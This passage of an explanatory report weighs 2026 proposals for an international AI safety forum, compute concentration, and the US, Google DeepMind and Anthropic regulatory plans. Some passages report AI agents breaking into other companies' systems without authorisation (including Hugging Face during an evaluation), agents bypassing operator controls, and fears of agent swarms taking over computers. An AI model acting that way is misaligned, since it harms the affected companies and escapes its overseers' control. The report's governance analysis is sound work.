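# Proposals for an international AI safety forum and the power of the countries and firms that lead in AI

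## What is an international AI forum, and who leads in AI today?

An international AI forum is a standing body in which governments, sometimes with companies and independent experts, agree on safety standards for artificial intelligence or share assessments of its risks. In 2026 several governments and the heads of several AI companies proposed such bodies for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. The best-known proposal came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He called in the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026 for a forum led by the United States that would set standards, analyse risks and open the technology to those who follow the rules. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), his reason was that no single country should dominate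 AI.

It is not obvious how one country's leadership of the forum would prevent one country's dominance of the technology. The pairing was deliberate, since OpenAI (2026) had already promised in its public policy agenda of 3 June to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" while backing a leading role for the US government in setting international standards. Strictly speaking, the two positions are consistent, because a country can lead a body whose rules also bind it, and a leader that accepts some rules may dominate less than one that accepts none. But the claim that a particular forum would work this way needs an argument, and the answer depends largely on what the forum does, its legal basis, and how far ahead its leader already is.

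Two developments made AI safety an international question in 2026. First, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without a person prompting each step, had entered other companies' computer systems without authorisation, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An agent that can do this can reach a computer in any country. Second, AI systems took over more of AI research, and OpenAI asked the US government to prioritise monitoring progress towards "recursive self improvement", in which AI systems build better successors.

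### What such a body can do

International bodies do four different jobs, and one body may do several. Some assess evidence. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, scientists review published research and report how firmly it supports each finding, and governments then decide whether to act on the report. Others set standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopts common rules for matters such as pilots' licences, and its member states write them into national law. A third job is inspection. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) staff visit nuclear sites to check that states have not diverted material to weapons. The fourth is distributing technology. Gavi, an alliance of governments, UN agencies, foundations and vaccine makers, uses donors' money to buy vaccines for poorer countries.

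The leading country has to give up more for some of these jobs than for others. It loses little by contributing to an assessment. A common standard constrains it only where the standard is stricter than its own rules, and a leader with a large say in the drafting can usually prevent that. Inspection demands more, since outsiders get to see what a government or a company would rather keep secret. Distribution requires the leader to give something away, but it also gives the leader influence, because it can attach conditions to what it hands out. In the case of AI, the condition would be that a country or a company can use frontier models only if it joins the forum and keeps to its rules. Gavi can choose among manufacturers for its vaccines, whereas an AI forum would have to obtain its models from the few companies whose conduct it is supposed to govern.

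Altman's one-sentence description of his forum covers standards, analysis and access but not inspection, although he names the IAEA as one of his models and writes that the forum could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs". It is hard to see how a body could govern companies without checking on them, and SiliconANGLE treated enforcement as the plan's open question.

### Treaty organisations and networks

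A treaty organisation or an informal network can do any of these jobs, and the choice between them affects who has influence. A treaty organisation is based on an agreement that states sign and ratify. The agreement sets out members' obligations, who votes and who pays, and it normally makes the organisation a legal entity with a permanent staff. The IAEA and ICAO are treaty organisations.

An informal network has no such founding law. Officials from national agencies meet, compare methods and agree on guidance, which each agency then applies at home as far as its country's law and government allow. In the Basel Committee, for example, central banks and bank supervisors agree on how much capital banks should hold, but their standards have no legal force until national authorities adopt them. The models that Altman cites (nuclear, aviation and finance) therefore take different legal forms,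 and the citations alone do not show which form he has in mind.

A network can start work within months and change course at a single meeting, but nobody can hold a member to what it agreed, and the founders decide whom to invite. A treaty takes years to ratify, but a small state that has ratified it can cite its text when a large state breaks the rules, and usually has a vote. These advantages are limited, because large powers often write privileged seats for themselves into treaties. Those privileges are at least in writing, whereas influence in a network tends to go to the members with the most expertise and the best access to what is being discussed. Governments that cooperate on testing AI have so far chosen a network.

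### AI safety institutes, CAISI and the international network

The members of that network are mostly AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. For example, they try to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon and whether its safeguards would stop them. The institutes depend heavily on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI works with the American and British institutes under voluntary agreements. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI credits their tests of capabilities and of safeguards against biological misuse with concrete improvements to its systems. This is the company's own account, but it does show what the institutes do with their access.

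The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), following an executive order that told US agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most 2026 documents use the name CAISI. On its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes the center as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research. The center evaluates the safety and capabilities of AI models, including foreign ones. According to NIST, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026. It also writes guidance. In October, CAISI and two US security agencies issued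 ten voluntary practices for cases in which an AI agent bypasses its operator's controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Safety testing is only part of CAISI's work. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed among its focus areas tracking the competition with China and shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". Promoting national industry is not improper for a national agency. But a US-led forum would presumably rely on CAISI for much of its technical work, so other governments would depend on the judgement of a body whose tasks include helping American companies sell abroad.

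They might also doubt that CAISI has the means. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026), CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings, and in August Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the White House had recently begun informally supervising CAISI's staff. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there. Critics fear that political pressure could alter or mute CAISI's findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it more standing and money. Both may be right, but a foreign government deciding whether to trust a CAISI test would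 care mainly about the risk of political pressure.

The institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and the United Kingdom's role as coordinator. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member and has backed other bodies, including the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026.

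The network's members work on testing methods, so that evaluations in Singapore and Canada, for example, yield comparable results. The network does not license models or inspect companies. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, members presented their first joint guidance, for outside organisations that test AI models. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI, lists what the guidance covers, which is how to define a test's purpose and choose suitable benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, draw out the most a model can do, and keep records. The guidance is useful technical work, but it sets standards only in a weak sense, since no member has to follow it.

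Even here, a leading member shapes the outcome. According to AISI, the joint guidance builds most notably on a NIST document. After San Diego, NIST (2026) wrote that the network's preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions. That is the American side's description of its own influence. Britain, which coordinates the network and has the far larger institute, surely has a good deal of influence too, and neither country needed a treaty to get it.

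### Who holds the computing power and trains the top models

Training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so the simplest measure of who leads is who has the computing power, or "compute". The research institute Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates. Its figures of 27 October 2026, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, put 72 per cent of the AI compute deployed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, counting the chips that China makes for itself. These shares come from customs records and production data, and smuggling makes the Chinese one uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought China somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate that would amount to roughly a third of all Chinese compute. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power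 of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.)

China is far behind in AI compute even with a generous allowance for smuggled chips, and its own chip industry will not close the gap soon. In September 2026, Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute that year as the American chip designer Nvidia, a share that could drop to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips. The United States is also vulnerable, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026).

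Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. The similarity to the 72 per cent above is a coincidence, since this share is based on who owns the chips, wherever they are, and American companies also build data centres abroad.

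The companies that own the chips are not always the ones that train the models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, OpenAI chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. For use as opposed to ownership, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Compute in use, million H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
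|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the top two developers is close to a guess. The growth is clearer, with OpenAI's compute rising about seventeenfold in two years. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, which would give these developers a little over a third of it, though the two counts may not refer to quite the same date. Epoch AI also thinks frontier developers probably do not use most of the world's AI compute, but expects their share could become much larger within a few years.

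The United States also leads in the models themselves, but by a much smaller margin. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI, whose data run to at least December 2025, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. (This must include models from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google.) Chinese models took seven months on average to reach the same level, with a range of four to fourteen months. Stanford's AI Index appears more favourable to China. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that the Stanford index counted 50 US models and 30 Chinese ones, and found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best of each.

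These findings are compatible because a delay that matters a great deal to competing companies can amount to a small difference in score. Epoch AI calculates that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a seven-month lag equals about eight points, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, scores roughly 152.

The contrast between the two leads affects what a forum could offer. If a forum refused its members' models to a country, that country could expect, judging by the record up to 2025, a Chinese model of similar ability within about seven months. If the developer published the model's weights, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro, the country could download and run it without anyone's permission. Finding enough chips to run it for a whole economy would be much harder.

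## What has OpenAI proposed?

Altman called for an international AI body three years before his *Financial Times* article. *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*, in The New Atlantis, recounts an early ABC News interview in which he imagined major governments and trusted international institutions writing a governing document for AI. In more specific testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, he recommended a national agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw a licence. He also wanted the United States to lead on international rules, and cited the IAEA as a precedent. He conceded that the idea might sound impractical, but said that very few companies supplied the necessary chips and that Washington had power over them.

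Six days later Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever went further in *Governance of superintelligence*, a post on OpenAI's website about AI far more capable than people. Under their plan, an international authority would oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, demand audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, backed by such an organisation. OpenAI has not since specified as much power for an international body.

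In a July 2024 article for the *Washington Post*, *A democratic vision for artificial intelligence must prevail over an authoritarian one*, Altman divided the world into blocs, which the 2023 plan had not done. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* summarised his premise as a race between democratic and authoritarian visions of AI, with the United States on one side and China and Russia on the other. Altman asked American companies for stronger security so that "our coalition maintains the lead". He still wanted new models of global governance, but the IAEA was now only one of them. Another was to link the AI safety institutes that several countries were setting up, and to add a fund that would help countries expand their computing capacity if they accepted democratic rules for AI. Two features of the 2026 plans, the use of the institutes and the exchange of access for compliance,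 go back to this article.

In *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, OpenAI gave more of the work to companies. It proposed that frontier developers agree on safety principles and share what they learn. It said that whether the whole field should slow down as AI systems came closer to improving themselves was a matter for "global decisions", but did not say who should make them.

### From India to Evian, February to June 2026

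In February 2026 Altman told the AI Impact Summit in India that the world might need "something like an IAEA" for AI. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*, he stressed that such a body must be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. A treaty organisation may not be able to do that, and OpenAI's next proposal was closer to a network.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, presented the proposal to reporters in Washington on 13 May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) carried Bloomberg's report of the briefing. Lehane still compared the body to the IAEA, but he said one way to establish it would be to connect CAISI with other countries' safety institutes. The United States would use its lead in AI to start this effort. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI would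 support a body led by the US and "including China as a member", but Lehane himself said only that countries including China could "potentially participate". Some press accounts have called China "co-equal" in this plan, but Bloomberg's report does not support that word, since it describes a body that the US would lead.

On 8 June, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the body a different purpose (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They wrote that there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects and reduce catastrophic risk. They argued that because commercial and national competition is hard to escape, the organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences can keep up. They did not name a country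 to lead it.

The argument is reasonable, because a company that slows down alone mostly falls behind the others. But in the same text they set OpenAI the goal of building an automated AI researcher, and expected that AI systems might do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* found that the call for a way to slow down fitted somewhat awkwardly with such ambitions. The two are compatible if OpenAI is willing to slow down only when its competitors must do the same, but then the promise means little until somebody creates the organisation.

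OpenAI wanted the world to be able to slow frontier development, but its proposals for American law are harder to reconcile with that aim. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, also from June, described the United States as particularly well placed to shape global governance, citing the federal government's classified intelligence, secure computing and expertise on weapons. CAISI, the US government's own tester, would have to evaluate the most capable models, but its role was to recommend mitigations and "not to approve or block deployments", according to the passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. It is unclear what should happen if CAISI found a model too dangerous to release.

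Altman presented the idea to heads of government on 17 June, at the G7 summit in Evian, France. According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026), he was the first company head to speak at a long working lunch, where the company heads and leaders discussed a forum, potentially led by the US, that could set global standards for advanced models. Lehane told reporters afterwards that countries and businesses had coalesced around a forum for "the different democratic countries", a description that no longer included China. He was promoting the idea, so his account of its reception needs some caution. It is also unclear how strictly he meant "democratic", since the guests included the president of Egypt, who sat next to Altman and whose country is not a democracy by any usual measure.

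Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had presented an international body mainly as protection against the dangers of AI. At Evian, it also presented joining one as a way for a country to avoid losing the technology. Lehane hoped that common standards would help countries keep their access to frontier models. His audience had reason to care because the Trump administration had shut down foreign access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, the week before.

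Reports differ on how much authority the companies meant to keep. *Governments Must Lead on AI Governance Instead of Ceding Responsibilities* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that Altman urged leaders to set global standards themselves and not rely on AI companies for governance. Analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, understood the companies to be asking governments to share some oversight responsibilities with them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised the G7 to accept the offer with critical changes, including government and civil society in setting the standards and making the results enforceable.

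### The *Financial Times* article, clause by clause

Altman put the proposal in writing two weeks later. SiliconANGLE reported that the forum would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, analyse risks and give access to those who follow the rules. Altman said it could also restrain the commercial race in AI.

"Accepted standards" could mean standards for measurement or for conduct. A measurement standard specifies how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, while a conduct standard forbids the release of a model that fails the test. Only the second kind restrains developers. Companies can also agree on measurement without a new forum, and OpenAI already does such work at the International Organization for Standardization and with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association it helped found. Altman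 seems to have wanted more than measurement standards. In a passage that the blogger Reece quotes, he wrote that the labs develop the technology but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules". He did not say who would have to accept the standards, and if it is the companies, elected representatives would not be making the rules.

The promised "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks" depends on who employs the experts and who lets them test the models. The developers control the models, so the experts would need the companies' consent or a law that compels access. It is hard for a body that one country leads to be impartial, and it would be harder if CAISI did the analysis, because CAISI has a role in promoting American AI. An international staff with its own budget would help, but SiliconANGLE does not report that the proposal includes one.

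In Altman's sentence, the only reward for nations and companies is access to the technology, and the only penalty is losing it. The forum would presumably own no models, so it would need developers to supply theirs on its terms, or the US government to keep them from outsiders, as the Commerce Department had just done with Anthropic's models. Losing access could hurt a country that buys American AI, but it would matter much less to a company that makes it, since OpenAI cannot lose access to its own models. The forum could perhaps bar a developer that breaks the rules from selling to members, but Altman wrote about receiving the technology, not selling it.

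To prevent racing, the forum would have to restrain the developers themselves. If one company spends three months on extra safety tests and a competitor does not, the careful company may lose customers. A common rule that makes both wait would remove that disadvantage, but it has to bind every serious competitor, and Chinese models have been only about seven months behind by Epoch AI's estimates. Altman's own precedent, the IAEA, also supports including China. He argued, in SiliconANGLE's summary, that rival powers have found ways to govern dangerous technologies together, and the IAEA began its work while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals.

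OpenAI did not draw this conclusion in its next statement, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), on 15 July. Lehane quoted Altman's description of the forum and explained how the United States could bring it about. American states would align their AI laws, Congress would turn them into a national standard, and the country would use that standard to create a global approach "built on democratic values". Other governments would therefore join after Americans had written much of the text. Lehane did not mention China or any power to slow AI development. He discussed slowing only as a harm that inconsistent state laws could do to the spread of "democratic AI".

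### The September plan

By September OpenAI was again discussing a slowdown. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on 9 September for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". He cited the capabilities of Astra, OpenAI's newest model, and early evidence that AI was accelerating AI research. He wrote that governments should agree on shared safety bars, and that safety should come first if developers could not meet them without slowing the growth of capabilities. He also wanted Congress to make safety requirements mandatory for the handful of companies at the frontier, with voluntary industry standards in the meantime. He argued that mandatory requirements would reduce the concentration of power, because those companies largely write their own rules today.

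OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* followed on 21 September and is the most detailed version of the plan. It covers frontier models and, above all, recursive self-improvement. According to *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026), the work would build on the safety institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Standards would be set through CAISI and national industry bodies. The list is close to the membership of the existing network of institutes, which also lacks China, but it adds Germany and India and leaves out the European Union.

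OpenAI suggested three subjects for the standards:

- how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, including how much research AI systems do autonomously inside a company
- how to keep humans in control, including which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

In *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*, Curi (2026) reports that an OpenAI official said the incident standards should cover test settings as well as the real world. This is a sensible addition, because a rule limited to released products would not have covered the break-in by OpenAI's agents, during an internal evaluation, into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

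OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether and how to put them into law. The three subjects mostly concern measurement and reporting, and even the rule on human review would bind a company only where its government adopted it. This nearly reverses OpenAI's position in 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for licences and the company proposed an international authority with inspectors. OpenAI now cited aviation and financial stability as precedents, where in its view countries share technical standards without giving up national authority.

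OpenAI said that the standards should not favour particular companies, countries or business models, but its case for American leadership was less neutral. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* reported that the company called the United States "well positioned to lead" because it is at the forefront of AI and influential in global networks of finance, trade, defence and technology. OpenAI added that American leadership would determine whether AI strengthens "the networks that the United States and its allies already have", and that failing to lead might weaken them. This may well persuade an official in Washington, but a government outside those networks would notice that OpenAI counts preserving American influence among the plan's benefits. OpenAI also gave a reason that applies to every country, that differing national rules could fragment testing and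 reporting and make cross-border risks harder to manage.

Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September, and Curi had reported that he would cover these proposals there. The Council was an odd place to do so because China has a permanent seat and a veto there, while the plan relied on a list of national institutes that did not include China's. The plan did not need a UN vote, though, because the institutes can work together without one.

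### Limits on AI without an international body

In the autumn OpenAI wrote more about slowing AI development and less about who would organise this internationally. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, available by late October, OpenAI promised concrete proposals for "pacing the frontier". These would combine collective action by developers with government measures, some intended to encourage international collaboration. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified degree. Altman endorsed the idea. Pachocki did not specify the first limit or a date for it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

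He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model gave probability *pᵢ* to the token that actually came in position *i*, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. The result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Companies would have to use the same text and the same unit, and somebody, such as a forum, would have to keep the text out of their training data.

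In its statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. It said that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a real competitive cost. It wanted common limits because it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies have comparable standards. This is a good argument for some kind of outside body, but OpenAI did not suggest an international forum. It addressed the commitment to "every frontier lab" and named neither an international organisation nor anyone to enforce the limits.

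### What OpenAI has left open

OpenAI's statements, and the press reports on them, leave most of the forum's constitution blank.

| Question | What OpenAI had said by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Members | China "potentially" (May); democratic countries (June); the institutes of ten named countries, with CAISI (September). No rule for admission |
| Votes | Nothing on who votes or whether the United States could block a decision |
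| Seat | Standard-setting would run through CAISI, a US agency. Nothing on a headquarters or an international staff |
| Funding | Nothing |
| Penalties | Loss of access to the technology, by implication (July). None reported in the September plan |
| Stopping a US firm | A "governance mechanism over the labs" (July), but no licences or approvals (September) |

Several of these gaps are normal at this stage, and a company can hardly decide how governments should vote. The last one is more serious, because the claim that the forum would govern the labs depends on filling it. Suppose the September plan were in force and a test showed a new OpenAI model was dangerous. Everyone could use the common standards to classify the result, and CAISI could recommend changes, but neither CAISI nor the forum could prevent the release. Congress could authorize another part of the government to do so, and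 Lehane has asked for mandatory rules, but then American law would be stopping the company, rather than the forum. OpenAI could also stop on its own, as Lehane says its internal safety framework requires when the risk is unacceptable.

### Conflicts over China and the power to slow development

OpenAI's position on including China has varied with the occasion. Lehane included China on the eve of Trump's meeting with Xi, but a month later, at the G7, he spoke of democratic countries. In September OpenAI left China off its list of institutes while Washington was making tentative approaches to Beijing, including about a possible hotline (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*). These positions could be reconciled if democracies shared standards and access while China took part only in reporting dangerous incidents, but OpenAI has not proposed this. Governments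 therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI wants an agreement between rivals or a club of American partners.

OpenAI's proposals have also differed on who should have the power to slow development. In 2023 it was an international authority, and in June 2026 it was an international organisation. On 9 September Lehane wanted governments to agree on when to slow or stop, and by November OpenAI was asking developers to bind themselves. The plan of 21 September is compatible with all of these proposals if the forum only supplies common measurements and somebody else decides when to slow down. That is probably the most consistent reading of OpenAI's position, but it leaves the forum without the power that Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organisation to have.

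## What have other AI executives proposed?

OpenAI has not settled who could stop a dangerous release. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, have given more definite answers. But both would start with a body inside the United States, and they have written much less about the international arrangements that should follow.

In October 2023 Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the world should start with a scientific panel like the one on climate change. He hoped it would lead to an AI safety research body like CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European countries fund jointly, and perhaps one day to one like the IAEA that would audit AI systems. That same month, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with him and later took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, called in the *Financial Times* for an International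 Panel on AI Safety. Its experts would tell governments what AI could do and what was likely to come next.

Suleyman had also proposed a "geotechnology stability board" to contain AI crises that cross borders, in a *Foreign Affairs* article written with the political scientist Ian Bremmer. It would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, in which finance ministries, central banks and regulators watch for threats to the financial system. All these ideas required many governments to agree before anything could start, whereas Hassabis's 2026 plan needs only one government's agreement.

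### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States establish a standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private non-profit that sets and enforces rules for its members, whose fees fund it. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists its main jobs as writing and enforcing rules, monitoring daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licensing securities professionals and resolving disputes. Its power over members comes from federal law. Nearly every brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve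 most changes to its rules. A firm can appeal against a fine or expulsion to the SEC and then to the courts. A firm that resigned to escape the rules would lose most of its business, whereas one expelled from a purely voluntary association can carry on selling.

Hassabis's body would have a board that includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Most of the money would probably have to come from industry, he wrote, because the body needs first-rate staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. It would work out how to assess models, and would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test for dangers to national security. The tests would cover cyberattacks and biological threats, and check whether AI agents try to deceive people or get round the agents' safeguards. The companies would help write the first tests. Later the body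 would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them.

A model would count as "frontier-class" if it scored above certain thresholds on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. Lower-scoring models, for example from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. Benchmark scores track capability more closely than computing power does, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one mediocre. But a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, whereas it learns the score only once the model exists. A rule based on the score therefore comes late for dangers that arise during training.

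At first, companies would voluntarily share models for review "up to 30 days before release". Hassabis wrote that formalisation "could quickly follow" once the assessment had proved effective and robust, and frontier models would then have to pass it before deployment in the US market. Thirty days is a maximum, and he gave no minimum. He also did not say when the second stage would start or who would decide that the tests were good enough to start it. Compulsory testing would presumably also require Congress to pass a law. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted the body to operate within months, ideally "before year-end", which seems feasible only for the voluntary stage.

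The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's plan within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, and Elon Musk of xAI called it "a good starting point for discussions". Three days after Hassabis published the plan, the White House was reviewing a proposal on the same template, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The companies' endorsements are limited evidence of commitment, since the first stage would require at most a month's notice from them, and they could withdraw.

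Hassabis relied on the American market to extend his rules to other countries. The rules could apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed", and he hoped that an effort begun by the US would lead to shared international standards. TechCentral considers China the clearest gap in the proposal, because he did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models. A Chinese company would have to pass the test to sell its model in the United States, but this requirement does little about companies that sell only elsewhere or that publish their models' weights.

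Hassabis also mentioned a much stronger power, which would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories if the situation were serious enough. In June, Altman and Pachocki wanted an international organisation to do something similar, but Hassabis would give the task to an American body that the laboratories would mostly pay for. He did not say who could order the slowdown or whether a laboratory could refuse.

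### Amodei's aviation regulator

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposed giving the government the power to stop the release of a frontier model. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He compared the regulator he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States.

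The rules would apply to models above a threshold of computing power. A qualified third party would have to test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The tester could be a federal agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects. The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if it judged the risk unacceptable. Amodei wanted to limit the government's power to these four risks and to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

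Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) identifies the main difference between the two proposals: Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model from the first day, whereas Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body under federal supervision that began with voluntary tests. Amodei's version is a stronger check on companies, including his own, but a bad government decision would also do more harm. The Commerce Department's action in June against foreign access to Anthropic's models showed that the government can already act abruptly without such an agency. A statute that defined four risks and included safeguards against favouritism might even leave officials less discretion than they have now.

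For the rest of the world, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies. Its members would coordinate their safety rules, share chips and chipmaking equipment, and deny both to adversaries. They would use AI to defend one another and share its economic benefits. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, and "less naturally aligned" countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. Amodei aimed to make membership steadily more attractive and staying outside less so. The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic, Google DeepMind CEOs Call for US-Led AI Alliance at G7 Summit* reports that Amodei and Hassabis both called for a US-led coalition of democracies at Evian, with Altman's backing.

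Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects that the coalition is a closed group of states, while the dangers extend beyond its members. A biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whatever their government's alliances. The objection has merit, but Amodei could reply that the coalition covers nearly all frontier companies, and that common rules for them would protect outsiders too. That reply gets weaker as Chinese models get closer to American ones. By September, Amodei was calling for an attempt to include China.

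### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going further than he had in June: the beginnings of recursive self-improvement, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers. He proposed slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work could catch up. He argued that extra time would have helped little in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that researchers need to study. Current models do show it, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

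He first proposed that each frontier company permanently host outside evaluators with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic immediately committed to this. His second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Such an agreement between competitors could break antitrust law, so it would need the government's support.

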